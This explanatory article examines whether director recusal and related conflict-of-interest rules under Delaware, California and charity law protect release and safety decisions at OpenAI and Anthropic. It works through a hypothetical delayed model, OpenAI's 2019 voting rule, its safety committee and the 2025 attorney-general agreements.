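# Does Director Recusal Protect Safety Decisions at Hybrid AI Labs?

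## What is recusal, and what would it have to do to protect a safety decision?

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. A judge does it when a relative is a party to the case, and a company director does it when the board votes on a contract with a firm the director owns. Some companies that build advanced AI raise billions of dollars from investors while promising to serve a public mission. Their boards may have to decide whether to hold back a profitable system because it could do harm, and recusal is one way to exclude directors who would lose money from the delay. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a rule in 2019 that reserved certain votes for directors without a financial stake.

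### Boards, duties and hybrid labs

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. OpenAI's business and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are both Delaware corporations. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a Delaware corporation's board oversees long-term plans, hires and fires senior executives, and either manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, directors rely heavily on those managers.

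Each director owes the corporation a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means getting the important information before deciding and critically reviewing what managers provide. Loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Courts will generally not second-guess a board that meets both standards, even if its decision turns out badly, so long as a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest.

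In an ordinary company, directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in a startup usually insist on board seats, and this practice is widely accepted. A director whose shares gain value when the company does well has a private interest that mostly matches the duty of loyalty.

That match weakens at a hybrid lab, an AI company that raises private capital but is legally bound to a public mission and gives some control to people who are meant to have no stake in its profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and has been able to replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic has no nonprofit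 parent, but a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" elects a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the public.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, they balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only where doing so advances stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026). A PBC's board largely decides how to balance the three interests, and courts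 have given little guidance. *Delaware public benefit corporations*, by the law firm Weil, describes the case law on PBC directors' duties as scarce.

The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) says the charter of OpenAI's PBC must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Delaware Attorney General (2025), who reviewed the same reorganisation, also wanted the safety mission to take priority over the PBC's financial interests. Anthropic describes its directors' general duty as a balance. The two labs therefore ask somewhat different things of a director facing a dangerous but lucrative model. However, a rule about what directors may consider does not change their shareholdings.

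### A model that should perhaps wait

Suppose a lab has finished a new model, and its testers find that the model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A fix would take three months. Whether to wait is a safety decision, meaning a choice to train, test, release, delay, restrict or withdraw an AI system on grounds of possible harm. The board has seven members, three of whom hold shares. Waiting would cost the lab a quarter's revenue from the model, and investors would value the company 2% lower. A director with $50 million in shares would lose $1 million, while a director without shares would lose nothing. The three shareholders are financially interested directors, which means they stand to gain or lose money from how the board decides.

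The figures are invented, but investors do watch for this. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit earnings from its most capable models. It put the company's value at $965 billion after its latest funding round, so each 1% is worth almost $10 billion to stockholders as a group. The public benefit duty might itself lead some investors to discount the stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

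A director who owns shares has good reason to avoid harms that would ruin the company, but much less reason to avoid harms that fall on outsiders or that nobody will trace back to the lab. A shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the public's losses have no such limit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

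In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware case, the plaintiff wanted directors to serve investors who own a slice of the whole economy, instead of maximising the value of one firm. The court observed that, under such a duty, directors with concentrated holdings in their own company could face lawsuits in which they would have to prove that their actions had not harmed the economy as a whole. The court was sceptical of the proposal, but its reasoning shows why a director's shareholding, which reassures investors at an ordinary company, becomes awkward once the director's duty extends to people outside the company.

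Recusal addresses a director's own financial interest but not the company's need for money. The four directors without shares still have to consider revenue, if only because a lab must pay for computing power to pursue its mission. At OpenAI, this concern extends to the nonprofit Foundation, which held 26% of the business when the reorganisation closed, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Even a Foundation director who owns no shares helps run a charity whose resources rise and fall with the share price.

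### How far out is out?

"Recused" can describe different degrees of absence. The least demanding is abstaining from the vote. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, a member who would profit personally from a contract is expected only to abstain, according to a passage reproduced in *Director Ethics, Conflicts of Interest & Recusal*, a guide for homeowners' associations. On the seven-member board, the three shareholders could therefore argue against the delay and then abstain while the other four voted. In a committee exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament raised the concern that someone who does not vote may still sway the others by staying in the room.

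A stricter rule requires the interested person to leave the room. Under the sample policy for tax-exempt health care organisations in Brauer and Kaiser's *Tax-Exempt Health Care Organizations Revised Conflicts of Interest Policy*, published by the US tax authority, that person may make a presentation but must leave before the board discusses the matter and votes. The presentation can be useful on a technical subject, since the chief executive may know more about the model than anyone else present, but it also lets the person with the most to lose frame the question.

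Much of a board decision takes shape before the meeting, as someone chooses the tests, drafts the options and negotiates with the people affected. ORIC's *Managing a conflict of interest*, a guide for Indigenous corporations in Australia, tells a conflicted director to avoid informal conversations that might influence colleagues. In its example, a director whose husband has a handyman business leaves while the board decides whether to use an outside company for maintenance, and again when it compares the quotes. An equivalent rule at the AI lab would keep a shareholding executive from picking the testers, editing the risk assessment or calling directors the night before the meeting.

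The fullest form of recusal also withholds the papers from the conflicted director. Margaret is not allowed to see the quotes or the staff's recommendations. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Handling Conflicts of Interest* likewise advises boards to exclude the conflicted director from the meeting and the vote, and to withhold the information, providing at most a redacted copy of the minutes. In another exchange on openparliament.ca, a witness said that members of a Canadian public funding body who declare a conflict do not receive the related materials and must leave the meeting. A person who knows what the others are reading can try to influence them from outside the meeting. At a lab with publicly traded shares, early news of a delay would also be worth money.

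Full recusal is hard to apply to a chief executive, because the chief executive's own staff write the board's papers. For a release decision, the board would need somebody else to prepare the decision.

Recusal is also only one of several ways to handle a conflict. The mildest is disclosure, which may involve nothing more than telling colleagues about the interest. In another of ORIC's examples, a director once worked with a job applicant but has not spoken to her in 20 years. The board notes the connection and lets him take part, which seems sensible for such a distant acquaintance. For larger interests, the OECD (2003), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warned in its guidelines for public officials that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict. Selling the stake removes the financial interest, though the director has to give up the investment.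 A company can also avoid appointing people with such interests. Directors of American charities may not take a share of the earnings, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains, and investors in a business that a nonprofit owns typically get no board seat. Anthropic's Trust applies a version of this idea to the people who choose the directors.

The OECD guidelines recommend recusal for a conflict that is unlikely to recur often. Where the conflict will continue, they treat case-by-case recusal as inappropriate and suggest reassigning some of the person's functions. The guidelines are written for civil servants and don't bind AI labs, but labs face the same problem. A lab makes safety decisions about every model it builds, so a director who owns shares has the same conflict each time while they hold them. A director who recuses from every release decision misses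 a large part of the job, and one who recuses only occasionally needs to explain convincingly why the other decisions were different.

### Shares, suppliers and salaries

So far the interest discussed has been a stake in the lab itself, through shares, options or some other claim on its profits. Such a stake gives a director an interest in every safety decision with a commercial cost, so it is the most pervasive kind of interest and the hardest to manage one meeting at a time.

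A director may instead own part of a company that deals with the lab, such as a chip maker or a builder of data centres. Conventional conflict rules fit this case best. Brauer and Kaiser define a financial interest as pay from the organisation itself, or ownership in or pay from an entity with which it has a "transaction or arrangement". When a contract comes up, everyone can see who should leave. But a board that looked for conflicts only in contracts would miss one in a decision to delay a model. The delay could shrink the lab's next order for chips, which would hurt a director who owns part of the chip maker.

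Careers and salaries can also create conflicts of interest. A chief executive who owns no shares can still lose a job, a reputation or a place in history if a competitor gets ahead. The OECD counts such non-financial interests, and treats negotiating for a future job while in office as a conflict. The American sample policy is narrower and mainly keeps people out of decisions about pay. Some limit is practical because almost everything a company does affects its employees' prospects, and a rule that counted all of it would leave no executive able to take part in anything.

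Recusal over a role does happen, however. When the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and safety committee, it said he would recuse himself in his government post from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, which covers rival companies' models too. This recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI, and is far broader than stepping out of a single vote.

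### Five conditions

The list below comes from tracing the delayed model through the lab and asking where a director's private interest could still influence the decision. No statute or company rule contains it. "Protect" here means keeping that interest from deciding the outcome. Disinterested directors can still make bad decisions, and a director with a fortune in shares may vote to wait.

1. **The interest is known and counted as a conflict.** In one merger case, a chief executive had not told the board about a deepened personal interest in the deal. The Delaware court held that fellow directors must know the exact nature of such a conflict, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Recent Delaware Cases on Managing Conflicts* (2020). Knowing is only half of it. Under the American sample policy, the remaining board members decide whether a financial interest amounts to a conflict at all. And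 under the Delaware Code, owning stock in a PBC does not alone create a conflict when directors balance profit against public benefit, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation.

2. **The question reaches the board.** If managers decide that the test results are good enough and release the model, there is no vote from which to abstain. The strictest recusal rule has no effect on a decision that somebody else has already made.

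3. **The recused person stays out of the whole process.** That includes choosing the tests, writing the papers and talking to colleagues in private, as well as the discussion and the vote.

4. **Those who remain are independent, informed and numerous enough.** Four directors are left in the example. If two of them owe their seats to the chief executive, or if all four know only what the chief executive's staff have told them, the interest has come back in by another route. Had six of the seven held shares, one person would be deciding for the whole company.

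5. **The decision survives pressure afterwards.** Investors without a vote can still withhold money. During OpenAI's leadership crisis, Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that Microsoft had no board seat but supplied the computing power on which OpenAI's technology ran. A delay that the board reverses within a week under threats of that kind has protected nobody.

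Recusal protects a safety decision only if all five conditions hold at once. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a chief executive who controls the information may also control what reaches the board. The arithmetic is therefore only a warning against judging a recusal rule by its wording. Later sections test the conditions against the labs' own rules, the law, research on other boards, and what has happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

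## What have OpenAI's rules said about directors with money at stake?

OpenAI's original rules had little need to address directors who held shares, because the nonprofit had no shares. The founding certificate in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, ruled out capital stock and barred directors from benefiting from the nonprofit's income or assets. The bylaws had an article on transactions in which a director or officer had an interest, including a section on a conflict of interest policy. Such articles deal with the classic charity problem of a director who wants to sell the charity something. The profit-making subsidiary of 2019 created another problem, since directors could now own part of the business their board was supposed to restrain.

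### Only directors without stakes may vote

The subsidiary, OpenAI LP, was a partnership in which investors and employees held capped claims on the profits. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the partnership. When it announced this structure, OpenAI (2019) said that only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's one example was a decision about payouts to investors and employees.

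The board had eight members at the time, so no more than three could hold stakes and at least five would be free to vote. The wording was also broad: it covered decisions where interests "may conflict", which seems to include ordering a three-month delay to a profitable model for the public's safety.

However, someone had to decide whether the rule applied, and OpenAI did not name a person or committee to do this or explain whether directors with stakes could take part. This hardly matters for payouts, because a dollar paid to investors is clearly a dollar the nonprofit doesn't get. It matters more for model releases. A director who believes the model is safe will see no conflict, because a prompt release serves both the investors and the mission. Only a director who already suspects that the model is dangerous will see one. To settle whether the rule applies, directors therefore have to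 argue about whether the model is safe, and those with stakes may take part in that argument even though the rule was meant to protect it.

The announcement restricted voting by directors with a financial stake, but set no limits on their joining the discussion or reading the board papers. It also did not define a stake. Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor, and OpenAI disclosed both facts without explaining whether the foundation's investment counted as his.

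The nonprofit enforced its general conflict-of-interest policy lightly. In a tax return on the 2021 form, OpenAI described enforcement in one sentence, saying that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy every year and answered their questions. Such a system relies on people to disclose their own conflicts.

### A stronger policy, unpublished

In the same tax return, OpenAI said it would provide its documents to anyone who asked. The magazine WIRED asked in December 2023, a month after the board had fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), which summarises WIRED's report, says that since its founding OpenAI had promised in its tax filings to give the public access to its conflict rules. OpenAI told WIRED that its policy had changed and gave it only a narrow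 financial statement.

Three months later, on 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm had finished investigating the firing, that Altman would rejoin the board, and that the company had strengthened its conflict of interest policy (Tong and Tiwary, 2024). The new policy takes up one line of OpenAI's own announcement, between new governance guidelines and a whistleblower hotline. That line does not specify whether the 2019 voting rule survived or who now decided that a conflict existed.

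Little more was public two years later. In May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, as part of an inquiry that covered Altman's outside investments. Its letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that the post-crisis board had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts, and that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details.

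The OpenAI nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports a written conflict policy, a duty on directors to disclose their interests every year, and eight independent directors out of nine. The nonprofit paid its directors nothing, while related organisations paid three of the outside directors $140,000 each. Fees of that size give a director a much weaker financial interest in any one release than a large shareholding would, but they come from outside the charity whose mission the directors are supposed to put first.

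### Altman leaves the safety committee

In May 2024 OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day evaluation of OpenAI's safeguards.

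In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman, Taylor and the five staff experts were no longer listed. OpenAI did not call Altman's absence a recusal, but for the committee's own work it goes further than abstaining from votes, because a non-member does not have to decide each time whether to step out.

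Altman gave up his seat on the committee but kept his vote on the full board. The committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release. Company leadership would also brief the committee on its safety evaluations, and Altman, as chief executive, still had authority over the people who prepared those briefings.

### What California and Delaware secured

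In October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that set the terms on which the state would not object to the company's reorganisation. Eight of its 28 clauses directly concern directors' interests or who makes safety decisions.

Clause 8 contains the mission-only duty on safety and security issues. It rules out considering stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest", a phrase wide enough to cover a director's own shares. The duty also applies to everything the SSC's members decide in that role, but the clause does not otherwise define a safety or security issue. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the company's original plan regretted that the duty did not explicitly extend to other areas where profit and mission might clash, such as lobbying.

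Clauses 9 and 11 give the SSC its power. It remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must grant it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the committee shared its authority with the full board, but the memorandum names only the committee.

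The exact extent of the approval right is harder to establish. It must be "consistent with current practice", and for the committee's powers the memorandum refers to a board document of 15 September 2024, which was not public when Not For Private Gain wrote about it in November 2025. The nonprofit must also warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the clause does not require California's consent.

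Clause 10 requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. Kolter, the first chair under the agreement, has no vote at the PBC but may attend every meeting of its board and board committees, and receives whatever information its directors regularly get. This unusual arrangement is close to the reverse of recusal, in which a director who has a vote leaves the room. The chair can follow the business without being responsible for its success.

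The clause applies only to the chair. At the reorganisation, OpenAI placed all the other Foundation directors on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance". Clause 14 therefore requires one more director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone within a year. Christiano, appointed in September 2026, a month before the deadline, is only a non-voting observer at the PBC, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires two directors outside the PBC's board, including the chair. California's version requires a "current" nonprofit director. If that means someone already on the board in October 2025, a new recruit does not satisfy it. The practical difference is small, and a newcomer may well be more independent than a colleague who has just left the other board.

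Even so, nine of the eleven directors sit on both boards. They include two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards when the OpenAI Foundation added them in July 2026. Not For Private Gain argued that if such directors end up loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's right to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors means very little, because they would be supervising themselves.

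The same statement highlighted a provision in the PBC's charter that lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carried one vote, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation's 26% would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Removal is therefore difficult, but a PBC director who delays a lucrative model cannot rule it out.

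The remaining clauses cover directors' independence, conflict policies and training. Clause 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. In 2019 the test was whether a director held a stake, which anyone with the partnership's records could check. The new test depends on the directors' opinions of one another, and Not For Private Gain expressed concern that the board might interpret it too narrowly.

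Clause 16 calls for "robust" conflict of interest policies without specifying what they must contain. It also reserves the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees for independent directors, which keeps Altman off all of them. Clause 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, covering their duties in each role. Outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer give the training, so one of the trainers works for the company whose interests the directors may have to put second.

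Delaware's terms largely match California's. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only duty, the SSC's place in the nonprofit, its power to halt releases and the separate chair among the conditions for not objecting. It also reports that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business, and that the two attorneys general pressed it to change the plan. The final terms are a large improvement on that proposal.

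### From who votes to what they may consider

None of these clauses requires a director with shares to abstain or leave when a safety decision comes up, and the memorandum doesn't repeat the 2019 limit on how many directors may hold stakes. OpenAI's conflict policies might impose either rule, but the memorandum doesn't require them to. The 2019 rule barred directors with a financial interest from voting, whereas the 2025 agreement lets them vote, limits what they may consider, and gives a separate committee the power to overrule them.

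One reasonable argument for the change is that it fits the OECD's advice against case-by-case recusal for recurring conflicts. A standing committee also avoids much of the trouble with the 2019 wording, because people can usually agree that the company is about to release a model, even when they disagree in good faith about whether investors' interests conflict with the mission.

The memorandum does not forbid members of the SSC to own shares in the PBC, though, so the committee may not be disinterested. Its members also serve the Foundation, a charity with a large investment in the business. Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. A three-month delay probably matters little over 15 years, so the effect on any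 one release may be slight. The more serious worry is that the warrant rewards bold bets over cautious ones, because it pays a great deal if the company succeeds spectacularly and nothing if it does only moderately well.

### What can a duty about motives achieve?

Clause 8 regulates a director's private reasoning. The director with $50 million in shares might vote against the three-month delay, explaining that a less careful competitor would otherwise win the market and that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission. A director without shares might sincerely give the same explanation. OpenAI itself justified the 2019 subsidiary by saying that its mission would require billions of dollars. Almost any commercial argument can be restated as an argument about the mission, and the shareholder may not know which of the two decided their vote.

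The duty still has some effect, mainly by helping directors who already want to wait. A colleague at an ordinary PBC can accuse a cautious director of neglecting stockholders' returns, but a director at OpenAI can reply that the charter forbids considering those returns, and this defense doesn't require anyone to know what a director is thinking.

It also changes what people can safely put in writing. A slide that weighs the revenue lost to a delay against the risk of an attack would be awkward evidence if a regulator later saw it. Staff may respond by preparing better papers, or they may just leave out the revenue figure, even though everyone in the room still remembers it.

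Outsiders could check compliance with the duty only through records. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require documents, written at the time of each important decision, showing that the SSC had considered the mission alone. Some record should already exist, because OpenAI stated in its 2024 tax return that the board and any committee acting on its behalf documented their meetings. California can also question the PBC's senior people every quarter and the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the clause that allows this does not mention the SSC. Minutes contain the reasons people gave, which a lawyer may have helped to phrase, so they are more likely to reveal that a committee never discussed a danger than that it discussed the danger and then put financial interests first.

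In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) proposed that the world judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This avoids having to judge motives, but a single release is weak evidence. If nobody misuses a model in its first year, the model may have been safe or the company may have been lucky. A long run of decisions would be stronger evidence, especially if it included models that the committee held back at a real cost to the business.

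## Does the law treat a safety decision as a conflict of interest?

The law mostly does not treat a safety decision as a conflict of interest. Delaware's conflict rules target directors who get something the other stockholders don't. A director with shares who votes on delaying a model gains or loses alongside every other stockholder, and at an ordinary company the law treats this shared interest as desirable. The answer may differ for a director of OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation who owns shares in the business, because the Foundation is a separate corporation with no stockholders of its own.

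### How courts review a conflicted decision

Suppose the lab buys $200 million of chips from a company that one of its directors owns. If the lab overpays, the extra money goes to that director, which is the classic breach of the duty of loyalty. A stockholder who thinks the lab overpaid can sue, and the outcome depends heavily on how closely the court examines the deal.

*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), an opinion from Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, describes the three levels of review that Delaware courts use. The default is the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to the directors unless the directors were disloyal, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent, which in corporate law means close to reckless. The middle level is enhanced scrutiny, which applies most often in a sale of the company and requires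 a judge to check whether the directors acted reasonably. The strictest is entire fairness, which typically applies when most of the board had a conflict of interest. The directors then usually have to prove that both the price and the bargaining were fair.

Recusal can move a case from one level to another. If the chip maker's owner stays out of the decision and a disinterested majority approves the purchase, a court will probably defer. Companies therefore have a strong legal reason to use recusal for deals that might end in a lawsuit, and much less reason to use it for other decisions.

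Entire fairness is a poor fit for a release decision. A judge can compare the price of the chips with what other buyers paid, but a release has no seller and no price. Enhanced scrutiny doesn't cover a release either. Cook quotes a passage from an earlier ruling that sets two requirements for that standard. The first is that "the realities of the situation can subtly undermine the decisions" of even independent directors, which describes commercial pressure on a lab's board rather well. The second is that the directors are intruding on rights that belong to the stockholders, which they don't do by releasing a model.

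### Section 144 before and after 2025

Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets out how a company can protect a deal in which a director has an interest. Under older judge-made law, such a deal could be void whatever its terms. In *Finding Safe Harbor*, Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2020) argue that legislators adopted section 144 only to remove this automatic invalidity, and that complying with it did not guarantee that a court would defer to the board.

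The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) made the section a much stronger shield. If a deal meets its terms, a court can no longer cancel the deal or award damages against a director or officer because of the conflict. The current text, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, offers three routes to this protection:

- Disinterested directors who know the material facts approve the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee must approve or recommend it instead, with at least two members whom the board has determined to be disinterested.
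- Disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

Section 144's protection holds even if the interested director negotiated the deal, attended the meeting and voted, so long as the deal meets one of the three tests. The section is therefore more lenient than *Robert's Rules of Order*, under which an interested member should at least abstain.

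Neff, Gerber and colleagues recount in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that legislators passed the Section 144 amendments after several controversial Chancery decisions. Opponents called the amendments unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected that challenge on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The plaintiff had argued that the legislature took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. The justices answered that the court can still hear these claims and that older statutes also limit what a successful plaintiff can get, according to a summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026). The justices also let the amendments apply to past deals that nobody was yet challenging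 in court when the bill was introduced.

If a company is listed on a stock exchange and its board finds a director independent under the exchange's rules, courts also presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. *Ayers v. Foley*, in June 2026, was the first decision to apply this presumption. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* explains that bare allegations of overlapping board service and business ties did not overcome it. The court dismissed a challenge to a $50 million grant of shares to the company's chairman but allowed claims over the directors' own pay to proceed, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). Anthropic has filed to go public, and its directors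 could benefit from the presumption once its shares are listed.

### When all the stockholders gain together

The director in the earlier example owns shares that would lose 2% of their value if the release were delayed. Section 144 covers dealings between the company and a director, or another organisation to which a director has ties. A release involves no such counterparty. Even if a court applied the section to a release, the director would need a "material interest", and the Delaware Code excludes any benefit that goes to the corporation or its stockholders generally, such as avoiding a 2% loss that all stockholders would share.

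This test works well against an insider who takes more than a fair share from fellow investors. At a hybrid lab, though, the stockholders as a group may gain from a release while outsiders bear the risk. The test will not detect this because it looks for differences between stockholders.

PBC law doesn't close the gap, even though a PBC's directors must consider outsiders. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning the PBC's stock "shall not alone" create a conflict when a director balances profit against public benefit, except to the extent that it would create one at an ordinary corporation. This rule has a practical justification, because founders and executives often own large stakes. Without it, almost any choice between profit and purpose could leave a PBC with a conflicted board, and judges might have to decide whether a clothing company's wage rise was "fair". But the same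 rule applies when a lab's directors decide whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The exception does cover some interests. A $20 million bonus to the chief executive for releasing the model by December could create a conflict at any company, because the other stockholders don't share the payment. A large stake in a rival that would gain from the delay could do the same. A stake in the lab's chip supplier is harder to classify. Section 144 would cover the chip order, but a plaintiff challenging the release would have to rely on the general duty of loyalty.

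Section 365(b) gives generous protection to a PBC director without a conflict. The director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook applied this test in July 2026 to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. An independent committee had approved an urgent financing that would raise two lenders' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

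Cook dismissed the case. The plaintiffs accepted that the committee was disinterested, and their complaint dealt only with stockholders' money. They did not allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about the other interests a PBC must consider. Cook treated the "sound judgment" requirement as a ban on waste, which a company commits only if it gets practically nothing for what it gives up. A profitable release would easily pass that test.

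The requirement to be informed could therefore matter more for safety than the requirement to be disinterested. If a board released the model without looking at the test results on biological weapons, a plaintiff could argue that the directors had not informed themselves about the people the model might harm. That argument would be equally strong whether or not the directors owned shares. The case might still be hard to win, because Cook left open how careless directors must be before they count as uninformed, and the standard under the business judgment rule is gross negligence.

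Section 365(c) also limits what directors might have to pay. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when applying charter clauses that protect directors from damages, or when determining whether the company can cover their legal costs. A PBC can choose otherwise in its charter. Cook noted that "absence of a conflict" might refer only to the directors who made the decision, or to the whole board. Recusing a conflicted director restores the protection for everyone else on the first reading, but may not on the second. MPower's directors had not relied on the provision, so Cook did not decide which reading was correct.

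OpenAI's charter complicates the question because it bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. A plaintiff could argue that such a decision involves no balancing, so section 365(c) doesn't apply, and that a director's shares create an interest that conflicts with the charter itself. The defendants could reply that a charter cannot remove a duty imposed by statute, and that owning the same shares as everyone else isn't a conflict at an ordinary company either. Nobody can be confident who would win, and the case law is only months old. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) discusses that first decision, the MPower ruling.

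The charter may help a plaintiff more directly. Section 144 does not stop anyone from seeking a court order on the ground that an act violated the company's charter or an agreement with a government authority. If minutes showed OpenAI's directors releasing a dangerous model to please investors, a plaintiff could base the case on the charter without having to prove that the directors' shares were a conflict.

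### What charities have to do

Charity law is stricter about who may be present. Treasury Regulation 53.4958-6, a federal tax rule, covers pay and property transactions between a charity and its insiders. If board members without a conflict approve the terms in advance, rely on comparable market data and promptly record their reasons, the tax authority presumes that the price was reasonable. A conflicted member may meet the others only to answer questions, and must be absent from the debate and the vote. The procedure is optional, but a charity that skips it loses the presumption. An insider who received too much owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they fail to correct it in time.

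The regulation comes much closer to full recusal than anything in section 144, but it covers no wider a range of decisions. The Foundation could use it to set an executive's salary, but it doesn't cover a decision to halt a model, because that decision neither pays an insider nor transfers property to one.

California's self-dealing rule, section 5233 of its Corporations Code, has the same limit. It applies when a charity is a party to a transaction in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. A majority of the board must approve the deal without counting the interested director's vote. The board also generally has to conclude, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not have got better terms with reasonable effort.

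The California rule covers charities formed under California law. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so the rule probably does not bind its board directly. But California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California. That authority gave the state leverage over OpenAI's reorganisation, which it used to obtain, by agreement, some protections that its self-dealing law would not have provided.

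Delaware's section 144 applies to the Foundation. The Delaware Code extends it to nonprofit corporations without stock, except for the option of approval by stockholder vote, but does not extend the PBC provisions to them. Section 365(c) can therefore protect a director when voting at the PBC, but not when voting at the Foundation.

The difference could be large for the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation. Since 2025, section 144 has covered an "act" as well as a transaction, including one that involves another corporation in which a director owns stock. An SSC order to halt a PBC model seems to fit that description. If an SSC member owned $50 million of PBC shares, that member would bear a personal loss from a halt, and the Foundation has no stockholders to share it. A shareholding that is harmless at the PBC might therefore be a material interest at the Foundation. No court seems to have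 tested this reading of the statute's wording. Even if it is right, section 144 would only make approval by disinterested members legally safer, and would not force the shareholder to leave.

### Who could bring a case?

Someone harmed by a model cannot sue a PBC's directors for weighing the public's interests badly. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to an outsider merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, although other laws may let an injured person sue the company. Only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI's valuation of the Foundation's stake in October 2025 implied that the whole business was worth about $500 billion, so 2% would have cost about $10 billion. Once a company lists on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

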